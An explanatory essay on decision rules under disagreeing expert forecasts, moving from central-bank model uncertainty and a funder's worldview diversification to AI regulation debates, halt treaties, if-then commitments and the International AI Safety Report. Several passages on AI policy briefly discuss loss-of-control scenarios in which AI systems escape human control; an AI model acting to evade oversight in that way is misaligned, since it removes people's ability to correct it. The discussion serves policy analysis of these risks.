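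Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent imagined a central bank with three models. In the first, named after Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation can permanently lower unemployment. In the second, named after Solow and James Tobin, it can do so only temporarily. In the third, named after Robert Lucas and Sargent, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so the best policy is zero inflation. The bank began 1960 with 98% of its weight on the first model and 1% on each of the others. Every quarter it updated the weights using actual data and chose the policy with the lowest weighted average loss across the models.

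By 1975 the Lucas–Sargent model had almost all the weight, yet the bank kept choosing high inflation. At the end of that year it planned to reduce inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years. At least one of the other models predicted that zero inflation would raise unemployment to Great Depression levels, and that it would keep rising. The expected loss under such a model was infinite and stayed infinite when multiplied by any positive weight, so the average behaved like maximin. The bank moved towards zero inflation only after new data had changed the older models' estimates enough that they no longer predicted disaster.

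The regulator could end up in the same position with finite losses. If a catastrophe without regulation caused a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, leaving the technology alone would have the same expected loss as strict restriction, even at the sceptics' probability of 0.001.

The predicted disaster, however, rested on a questionable statistical choice. Cogley and Sargent's imaginary bank estimated the two older models by using unemployment to explain inflation. For the end of 1979, lowering inflation by one point for two years would then cost an estimated 23% of a year's output in one model and 64% in the other. When Cogley and Sargent reversed the equations and used inflation to explain unemployment, the estimated cost was close to zero. Both versions fitted the data comparably well. When one alarming model controls a committee's decision, the committee should therefore examine how that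 model produces its disaster before arguing about how much weight to give it.

A simpler explanation for the delay may be that officials still believed models like the two older ones. Cogley and Sargent quote a 1978 collection of essays in which leading policy economists gave such models a high probability. One of them, Arthur Okun, put the cost of each point of lower inflation at about $200 billion, or roughly 10% of annual output. If officials shared these views, they were following the model they believed, without an unlikely model overriding it. Cogley and Sargent accept that other explanations contain some truth, including the Federal Reserve's slowness to notice that the sustainable rate of unemployment had risen. Their calculation shows that a careful bank could have delayed because of a model it thought unlikely, but not that the Federal Reserve did so.

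Adding more models would make the problem worse. With enough unusual models, every policy might produce an unbounded loss under at least one of them, and the calculation could not rank the policies. One remedy, called *Occam's window*, drops models whose probability falls below a threshold. The threshold then determines whether the alarming model dictates the choice of policy or has no influence on it.

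### What staff calculate and what committees decide

Committees don't base the final decision on these calculations alone. Federal Reserve staff prepare a main forecast and alternative scenarios, but each policymaker submits a separate projection based on their own view of the right policy. In June 2025, seven of the 19 policymakers expected no interest-rate cut that year, while ten expected cuts totaling at least half a percentage point. The published median was a cut of half a point, but it didn't commit anyone to cutting rates.

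The Bank of England has moved towards publishing scenarios since Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, reviewed its forecasting in April 2024. He recommended dropping its fan charts, which showed a range of probabilities around a central forecast, and publishing alternative scenarios. The Bank's May 2025 report included one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. That month, five committee members voted to cut interest rates by a quarter of a point, two voted for a half-point cut and two for no change.

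In August 2025, four committee members voted for a quarter-point cut, four for no change and one for a half-point cut. No option had a majority, so the committee held a second ballot, in which the member who had wanted a half-point cut voted for the quarter-point one. At both meetings the outcome was the median member's choice, although the members had not agreed on a model.

In its 2025 strategy update, the European Central Bank said that its decisions should take account of risks as well as the most likely path for the economy, and that scenarios are one way to do this. In June 2025 its staff published a mild and a severe scenario for the tariff dispute. The bank doesn't publish its policymakers' individual votes, so outsiders can't see how much weight each policymaker gave to either scenario.

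A scenario without a probability shows what would happen if a rival view were right, but not how much weight that view should get. Committee members can average the scenarios, plan for the worst one or ignore them all, and the published figures alone won't show which they did. This flexibility helps a divided committee agree on an interest rate, but it makes the committee's approach to disagreement hard to check.

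### Frequent feedback

A central bank can be this informal because it can usually correct its mistakes. In the example with two economists, a move of 0.8 leaves a gap of 0.6 if policy is weak and overshoots by 0.2 if it is strong. Without other shocks, the bank could tell from one result which economist was right. If there were independent shocks with a standard deviation of one point, it would need 16 comparable results to identify the right economist about 95% of the time.

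Real economies are harder to learn from, because interest rates take time to have an effect and a bank can't keep repeating the same experiment. Blinder and Lucas both warned against changing policy merely to learn how the economy works. Still, a committee that moves too little in March can move again in May, so Brainard's partial correction is less risky than it would be if the bank had only one chance.

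A regulator facing a catastrophe that can happen only once has no comparable series of results. Without observations, a test between the sceptics' model and the concerned group's model is no better than a coin toss, so its detection-error probability is 50%, as it would be for any other model the imaginary opponent might choose. The method a central bank uses to judge when its fears have become implausible therefore sets no limit on θ for this regulator.

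## Dividing money and weight among worldviews

A philanthropic funder can back several options at once, unlike a central bank, which has to set one interest rate. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, made this a policy, and its co-founder Karnofsky explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He used *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, moral values or how to handle uncertainty, and these are often hard to tell apart.

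His clearest example compares people with hens. By the estimates he used, the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the loss of one year of human life for about every $100 it received, while campaigns against cages did the equivalent of adding a year to a hen's life for every cent spent. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human's year matters 100 times as much, the campaigns still did 100 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter at all, the campaigns did none. Few moral views would make the two causes about equally good, so a funder who acts on a single worldview will probably put everything into one cause.

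### Reasons to spread the money

Karnofsky called the alternative *worldview diversification*, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. His first argument relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best gives 5 × 2 = 10 units, while splitting it evenly gives 5 + 9 = 14.

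This is an expected-value argument, and it weakens as the gap between worldviews grows. The even split stops being the better choice once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. If returns diminished at the same rate at every scale, the best worldview's ideal share would be 53% if it were five times as good, but 99% if it were 100 times as good. The hen example therefore gives the argument little support. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar value. He thinks the plausible ones meet this condition, because he doubts the calculations that put one far ahead. The argument depends mostly on that judgement, which some people who prioritise the far future reject. They would favour their cause even if the case for it had a 99% chance of being wrong.

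Karnofsky's argument from fairness doesn't require comparable worldviews. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more money than the rest will put some of it into everyone's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much by their own standards, while the others would gain far more by theirs. A critic can reply that nobody made this agreement and that the funder already knows it is rich.

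Diversification also has option value, since a funder with staff and contacts in many fields can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. Karnofsky didn't think the policy made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is best.

### Weights, budgets and bargains

None of these reasons determines how much each worldview should get. A funder could use any of three methods:

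- **Weighting.** The funder gives each worldview a probability and chooses the grants with the highest expected value, as the regulator did when it averaged the two groups' forecasts.
- **Budget splitting.** Each worldview gets its own sum of money, which staff spend by that worldview's standards.
- **Bargaining.** The funder imagines a representative for each worldview and asks what deal they would make. In a *moral parliament*, an idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, delegates hold seats in proportion to the probability of each moral theory. *Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal.

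Weighting suits disagreements about facts, like the one between the sceptics and the concerned, who measure losses in the same units. People with different values may have no common unit, a problem that Open Philanthropy described in January 2018. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a human life is worth 100 hens' lives and that it is worth a million. If the funder averages the value of a hen in human lives, one human is worth about 200 hens. If it averages the value of a human in hens' lives, one human is worth about 500,000 hens. The two averages could favour opposite grants, even though the probabilities are the same.

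Budget splitting and Nash bargaining avoid this problem, because neither compares one worldview's units with another's. They therefore suit moral disagreement better than factual disagreement. Open Philanthropy considered a worldview that had a 20% chance of being right and whose grants would do 1,000 times as much good as the alternatives if it were. If the doubt is only about facts, expected value strongly favours those grants, but splitting the budget by probability gives them just 20% of the money.

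Disagreements about method are harder to classify. Some people favour conventional causes because they distrust speculative calculations. Open Philanthropy thought that assessing their objection with another speculative calculation would beg the question, so it saw a case for separate budgets for these disagreements too.

### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

The 2018 plan combined all three methods. It distinguished a long-termist worldview, which judges grants by their effect on civilisation's distant future, from two near-termist ones, one counting only humans and the other counting animals too. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its capital for long-termist giving and about 10% for "straightforward charity", such as global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, but had not settled the other shares. The shares would depend on how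 plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it were right, and imagined deals between worldviews. Under one deal, long-termist causes would get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse proved higher than expected.

Coefficient Giving, which announced its new name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), now lists four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification*: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Karnofsky began with expected value, but Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common moral scale the most compelling reason to diversify. It says it generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, without a precise formula.

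Within global health, however, Coefficient Giving compares grants on a common scale. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes a commitment worth a little over 10% of the organisation's expected giving for the year. The main aim was to make the last dollar do about as much good through GiveWell as through its own global health grants. This was not a fixed budget, and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) then announced a one-off increase, mostly because the organisation expected more money for such work in future. If its other giving had stayed as planned, GiveWell's share would have risen to about 40%. The actual share is probably lower, because *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes increases across the whole global health portfolio.

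Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and his co-author on the GiveWell announcements disagree about whether diversification was an additional reason for the grants. Berger sees modest extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced programmes alongside riskier work, while his co-author thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already captures those benefits.

Coefficient Giving compares returns across worldviews only some of the time. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Total giving exceeded $1 billion in 2025, and technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. These figures are for programmes, not worldviews, and they depend on what each programme includes. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, counting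 security and training as well as technical safety. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Eric Dalva’s quick takes*, the organisation now lists only selected grants, so outsiders can't easily check whether long-termist giving reached 50%.

Coefficient Giving's record shows that a large funder can work from several worldviews for a decade, and it gives some support to the argument from option value. The organisation began funding AI safety in 2015 and already had specialist staff and grantees when it decided to spend much more. But its main funder's assets had also grown by about 50% since the end of 2023, which would have allowed more giving under any policy. Coefficient Giving credits its grants with saving over 100,000 human lives, based on GiveWell's estimates, and improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals. Judging whether a single cause would have done more good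 would require comparing those two results, and the organisation diversifies because it doesn't think it can make that comparison.

### Gains that separate budgets miss

The standard objection to budget splitting is that it can leave every worldview worse off by its own standards. Suppose two teams with different worldviews have one unit of money each. Each team values a unit spent on its own favourite project at 1, on the other team's favourite at 0, and on a shared project at 0.6. If each funds its favourite, each gets a value of 1, but if they both fund the shared project, each gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

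| Method | Choice | Value to team A | Value to team B | Choice if A's numbers are all ten times larger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Weighting, equal weights | Shared project | 1.2 | 1.2 | A's favourite only |
| Separate budgets | Each team's favourite | 1 | 1 | No change |
| Nash bargaining | Shared project | 1.2 | 1.2 | No change |

Weighting also selects the shared project, but only if the teams' units are comparable and each team has between 40% and 60% of the weight. The teams won't reach it by acting separately, because if A alone switches to the shared project, A ends with 0.6 and B with 1.6. They need an enforceable agreement, which is easier to get inside one organisation than between rival donors.

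Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, finds a similar loss over time that doesn't depend on a shared project. Suppose an extra $1 million this year would achieve 10 units for team A or 2 for team B, and next year it would achieve 4 for A or 6 for B. Moving $1 million from B to A this year and the same amount back next year leaves A ahead by 6 and B ahead by 4. Fixed annual budgets prevent this trade. Sempere acknowledges that Open Philanthropy's actual system was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticises.

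One reply is to let the teams trade, as the 2018 plan had already suggested. Sempere agrees that trading could fix the flaw but considers it a hack, because the terms would depend on each side's negotiating position and skill. Nash bargaining replaces the haggling with a fixed rule, but the result still depends on the starting budgets. If A began with 1.5 units of money and B with 0.5, the rule would put just over half the money into the shared project and the rest into A's favourite. A would end with about 1.58 units of value and B with about 0.63.

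Coefficient Giving accepts that diversification won't maximise impact by any single standard. That answers critics who want one standard for everything, but not this objection, because both teams would gain by their own standards and nobody would have to compare their units.

A better defence is the practical one Open Philanthropy gave in 2018, that stable budgets help specialists plan, and that comparing every grant with those in other fields is impractical because different people know about each field. These reasons could justify ignoring small gains from trade, but not large ones. Opportunities to pool money may also be rare, because two teams with equal budgets both gain only if each thinks the shared project is more than half as good as its own favourite. Trades between years don't have that limit.

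Sempere would rather estimate how much progress in one field is worth compared with another, then move money until the last dollar does equal good in every field. He thinks better estimates would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a funder with tens of billions. But he calls such estimation "very rudimentary" for speculative long-termist work. His proposal also returns to weighting, so the funder would still have to decide how many hens count as much as one human.

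### Counting worldviews and setting their shares

If a funder gives every worldview an equal budget, the split between causes depends on how it counts worldviews, even if nobody's beliefs about the future change. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan started from the questions of whether animals matter and whether the distant future should dominate. Combining the answers gives four worldviews, two of them long-termist, so equal budgets would put half the money into long-termist causes. But the two long-termist views recommended much the same grants, and Open Philanthropy treated them as one, which would reduce the long-termist share to a third. On the current list of four, global catastrophic risk would get a quarter.

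Shares based on probability avoid the problem. If the two long-termist views each have a 25% chance of being right, merging them gives one view with a 50% chance, and their combined budget stays the same. The funder then has to estimate the probabilities. Open Philanthropy suggested using the chance that one would endorse a worldview after extensive reflection, which nobody can check. Its 10% for straightforward charity instead came from its managers' shared intuition that the amount should be significant. Karnofsky thought that under 1% would clearly be too little and over 50% probably too much.

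Under the 2018 plan, staff would each propose allocations, discuss their differences and summarise the proposals, perhaps using medians. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the foundation Good Ventures, would make the final decision. Donors are entitled to give away their own money as they choose, even on an intuition. But a regulator imposes its decision on people who hold the worldviews it rejects, so it owes them a reason for the weights.

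### When the decision can't be divided

A funder can give half its money to each side, but a regulator often has to either license a technology or ban it. If it lets one company release a dangerous technology, the people who wanted a ban are exposed to the danger too.

A lottery is one substitute. Sempere quotes a proposal to follow each moral theory as often as one thinks it is right, so a theory with a 20% chance of being right decides 20% of cases. A regulator that trusted the sceptics and the concerned equally would toss a coin to decide whether to restrict the technology or leave it alone. Before the toss, both groups would expect to lose less from safeguards than from the lottery, so the lottery misses a gain to both sides, just as separate budgets did.

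Whether bargaining could lead to safeguards depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the alternative is the coin toss, both groups gain from safeguards. If the law permits the technology unless the regulator acts, the sceptics already have the outcome they like best, so they have no reason to compromise. If the law forbids the technology until the regulator approves it, the concerned group has no reason to compromise. The group that benefits from the default might still give way in return for a concession on another technology.

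The regulator can avoid this dependence on the default by weighting the two groups' forecasts instead, because they disagree only about a probability.

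## Proposals for AI policy under contested risk estimates

Weighting the two groups' forecasts makes sense only if the numbers are meaningful, and some prominent writers on AI policy think they are not. There is no agreed alternative. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists an unsolved problem: how developers of *frontier* AI, the most advanced kind, should trade off competing goals when uncertainty is high.

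In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Their opponents expect *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task), possibly within years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will reach a consensus, because the camps disagree about both the future and what counts as good evidence.

They don't expect compromise to work either. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they call *nonproliferation*, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which they consider a greater danger if AI is a normal technology. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. They reject cost-benefit sums because they distrust the probabilities and because nobody can be sure whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. They think governments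 should prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

### No-regret policies and their limits

Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures that make society more resilient to AI into four groups.

| Aim | Examples | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | Free press, fair labour markets | No regret |
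| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | No regret |
| Prepare direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | No regret |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open model releases, competition, several regulators | Helps if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

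A *no-regret policy* is one that each camp, by its own estimates, would rather have than not. This is a demanding test. Suppose that, with no other regulation in place, incident reporting would reduce the loss from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 900. The concerned group would accept a cost of up to 25 for it, but the sceptics would accept only 0.1. The sceptics would support a more expensive scheme only if it had other benefits, such as exposing everyday faults. Most of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" have such benefits.

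These measures also do not settle the main decision. With incident reporting alone, the concerned group would still expect to lose 225, so it would want strict restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to pursue the measures that spread AI widely, though cautiously and with more readiness to change course. These measures could do harm if superintelligence is coming, so they fail Narayanan and Kapoor's own test. Narayanan and Kapoor don't state a probability for superintelligence, but their advice implies that it is low enough for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. For example, if promoting open models would gain 10 in a normal future and lose 1,000 in a future with superintelligence, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of superintelligence were below about 1%.

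Being ready to change course would raise that limit for policies a government can reverse, such as having several regulators. It would raise the limit much less for open models, because nobody can recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation makes AI more dangerous in the long run by creating single points of failure. If that were true even of superintelligence, spreading AI widely would also be a no-regret policy, and they wouldn't need to put it in a separate group.

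### What the camps say to each other

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the idea that policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor define these as risks whose true probability might be zero and contrast them with nuclear war, but forecasters disagree about the probability of nuclear war too. The reply cites quartiles of 16% and 40% for a nuclear war before 2050, and two skilled groups whose estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one differed by a factor of ten.

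The reply also compares AI with COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. It recommends acting on the best available estimate, because otherwise extreme uncertainty becomes a reason to behave as if the danger didn't exist. This is a good objection to promoting open models on the assumption that AI is a normal technology. It is less fair to the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, since they want early warning systems and so aren't ignoring the danger.

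The AI Futures Project denies that controlling superintelligence requires a ban on open models. It expects the leading companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones, so it would concentrate on those companies and on treaties between countries. If the companies' systems do become dangerous first, the two camps' policies conflict less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agree on 11 points. According to the text in Asterisk, they all support:

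- transparency about developers' safety measures
- regular independent audits
- stronger protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- keeping current AI from controlling critical systems on its own
- watching for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret

The camps support some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside controls to help manage advanced AI, while *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The list includes no position on whether governments should halt development or restrict open models. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also proposes shared aims: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough international stability to build it. Both camps could accept those aims and still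 disagree about restriction.

Agreement hasn't been enough to get policies adopted, either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on shared proposals such as transparency and auditing. They suspect that resilience is hard to win support for because it needs many public bodies to cooperate, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

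### How high to set the bar for restrictions

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification should be.

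In the regulator's table, a higher bar works like an extra loss from restriction. An extra 50, as in the first section, would make even the concerned group prefer safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how high the bar should be, so two officials could accept the principle and reach opposite decisions.

They also argue that nonproliferation would gain little. Nuclear controls rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, while open AI models are only months behind the best closed ones. They therefore recommend that governments invest in defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids, and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

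A few months could still help if defenders use them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release might provide that time. Their argument is also mainly about misuse, whereas the AI Futures Project worries most that a leading company will lose control of its own system. Widespread access to slightly older models wouldn't prevent that.

### The expected-value case for stronger action

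Supporters of a halt often start from an extinction risk of about 10%. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². They argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how societies manage other risks. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

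This comparison leaves out the cost of the precautions. At 10%, safeguards are the regulator's best option. Restriction is better only if a catastrophe with safeguards in place would cost more than 820, rather than the assumed 500. Scher and colleagues would probably accept the higher figure, because they think nobody, regulators included, knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Their case therefore depends on both the probability of catastrophe and how badly safeguards would work.

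Some proponents of a treaty to halt AI development acknowledge that a halt would give up benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the possible errors in deciding whether to sign a similar treaty. Wrongly refusing to sign could mean extinction, while wrongly halting could mean losing AI's benefits and falling behind countries that ignore the treaty.

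Even at the sceptics' probability of 0.1%, restriction would be the best option if a catastrophe under the other two policies were about 160 times as bad as in the table. Someone who counts all the people who might otherwise live in the future could easily accept that multiplier. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such losses depend on contested moral views, and that calculations with infinite losses tend to give absurd results.

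The expected-value argument is easier to make for spending on safety than for a halt. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites the economist Charles Jones in arguing that societies probably invest too little in AI safety.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China that would leave about a decade to work on safety and keep the process reversible. Reversibility gives the plan option value, provided both governments can detect cheating.

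### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests asking experts for the belief and plausibility of an outcome, not just its probability. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for the outcome, and *plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. That justifies 80% belief in his guilt but no belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence either way. The plausibility of his guilt is therefore 100%.

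An expert's view is then three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who says only "15%" has not explained whether the other 85% reflects ignorance or evidence of safety. Lohn uses several methods to combine the views of experts who say 15% and 20%.

| What the rest of each estimate means | Combination rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
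|---|---|---:|---:|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance, which raises the plausibility of catastrophe to 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71 = 0.042.

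Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling instead. The sceptics and the concerned had debated the same arguments for eight weeks, so their forecasts were hardly independent.

Dempster's rule can mislead even when the evidence is independent. In the earlier example, two experts' separate evidence had raised their estimates from 1% to about 9%, and the correct combined estimate was about 50%. Dempster's rule gives 1% if the remaining 91% or so of each expert's estimate is assigned to safety, because each 9% then counts as evidence against the danger.

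The regulator still needs a decision rule after combining the forecasts. If the remainder of each forecast is treated as certainty that the harm won't happen, Dempster's rule combines 0.1% and 25% into about 0.03%, so the regulator would not restrict the technology. Under the same assumption, Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.025% and a plausibility of 25%. Lohn warns that these aren't always valid bounds on a probability. If the regulator used them as bounds anyway, it would have almost the original range, and maximin and minimax regret would still disagree. If the remainder is instead treated as ignorance, the range runs from about 25% to 100%, and restriction is best throughout.

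Lohn acknowledges that the variety in results is an important shortcoming. The method is more useful for identifying what experts disagree about. The two groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics had much stronger evidence of safety and the concerned group admitted more ignorance. Policymakers would then learn more by examining the case for safety than by repeating the argument about catastrophe. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, which takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a combination rule.

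### If-then commitments

AI companies' safety policies often contain *if-then commitments*, which require stronger safeguards or a halt if a system reaches a specified level of capability. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach that level can still agree on what to do if it does.

Suppose the regulator restricts the technology only if a test indicates danger, and restricting it causes a loss of 100. A harmless technology has a 5% chance of being restricted by mistake.

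| How the test and the commitment work | Expected loss, sceptics | Expected loss, concerned |
|---|---:|---:|
| The test detects 90% of dangers and the regulator always acts | 5.2 | 51.3 |
| The test detects 50% of dangers and the regulator always acts | 5.5 | 141.3 |
| The test detects 90% of dangers but the regulator acts half the time | 3.1 | 150.6 |

The concerned group prefers the first plan to all the others, and the sceptics rate it only about 4 worse than leaving the technology alone. But that group prefers an if-then plan to immediate restriction only if the regulator would detect the danger and act on it at least 68% of the time.

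Competing companies' promises to halt may be less firm than Mengesha describes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a rationale, because pausing alone might achieve little if a less careful rival took the lead. But the commitment now depends on Anthropic's competitive position as well as on the danger.

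Mengesha wants a public registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their if-then plans, including what would trigger action and what resources they would commit. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. In experiments on climate cooperation, participants who don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies stop contributing enough to avoid it, partly because they doubt that others will act. A registry could reduce that doubt, though Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they can't or won't carry out.

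Mengesha presents the registry as a way to apply robust decision making to frontier AI. This method tests plans across many simulated futures. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, also promotes such simulations. Mengesha runs no simulations, so the case for the registry rests on experience in fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. AI planners also have no model comparable to the Colorado planners' model of how water moves through reservoirs, and their simulations would have to include rival accounts of how AI causes harm.

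### Economic models of an uncertain technology

A regulator may also know less than the companies it regulates. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer who learns privately about a technology's dangers and wants to develop it further than the regulator does. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. This policy charges a fixed fee to enter, adds no charge for further development, and sets a hard limit on how far development can go.

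Below the limit, the fee does not distort the developer's decision whether to stop after bad news. The limit guards against *weak optimism*, in which the developer becomes confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop.

For example, suppose a developer would gain 100 from releasing a technology and pay half of the 1,000 that a catastrophe would cost. It would release the technology if the probability of danger were below 20%, although society would benefit only if it were below 10%. The developer and society both start with an estimate of 25%. A trial then passes without an accident. Even a dangerous technology had a 60% chance of passing, so the estimate falls only to 16.7%, but the developer now releases the technology. Without a limit, a series of accident-free trials can lead to disaster.

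Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator raise or lower the limit as its beliefs change. But they apply maximin to what the developer might learn, not to rival expert forecasts, and they assume that the regulator and developer start with the same probability. A regulator that started with the sceptics' probability would allow more development than one that started with the concerned group's, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

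The best policy also depends on how people learn about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an earlier model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which the regulator and developers can't affect how fast people learn. In a later model by Joshua Gans, people learn only if somebody adopts the technology.

The difference could reverse the regulator's decision in the earlier example, which involved a free five-year study of a technology that nobody can withdraw once it is in use. Restricting the technology during the study was best, with an expected loss of 62.9, because the study would produce an answer even while the technology was restricted. If only use can reveal the danger, the regulator learns nothing by restricting it, and the expected loss from restriction rises to at least 80. Safeguards are then the better choice, with an expected loss of 72.9.

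## What AI reports and laws have done about expert disagreement

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem assumes that the regulator and the developer start with the same probability. Lawmakers have had to write AI rules without that agreement. They gave reasons and imposed duties in their reports, veto messages and statutes, but they did not name a decision rule in any of the texts discussed here. Matching a text to a rule is therefore an interpretation, and often more than one rule would fit. In the regulator's example, a law requiring safeguards could result from minimax regret, an equal-weight average, or a deal between one official who wanted restriction and another who wanted no law.

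### International reports that recommend no policy

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments supported a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The contributors include people on opposite sides of the disputes described earlier. The senior advisers in both 2025 and 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who defended 10% as a reasonable estimate of the danger, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy.

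The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) states that its 96 contributors still disagree on major questions, including the likelihood of *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the summary, some experts consider loss of control within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the result could be so severe.

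The summary doesn't attach numbers to these views or count the experts who hold them. A minister couldn't build a credal set from the words "implausible" and "likely", or weight the experts. Gajdos and Vergnaud wanted commissions to report divergent opinions in more detail than this. But asking every contributor for a probability might have produced numbers that few of them trusted.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces expert disagreement about loss of control to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This breakdown is useful to a regulator because the answer to the last question depends partly on policy. An expert who calls loss of control implausible may be assuming that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

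Neither report recommends a policy. The experts whom governments nominated to the 2026 advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and some 30 countries can probably accept a shared account of the evidence more easily than a shared law. Another reason is that the 2025 report leaves most of AI's benefits outside its scope, though Bengio notes that policymakers have to weigh them too. The report therefore helps the regulator estimate the probability of a catastrophe and the loss it would cause, but not the benefits that strict restriction would forgo, which any decision rule needs in order to choose an option.

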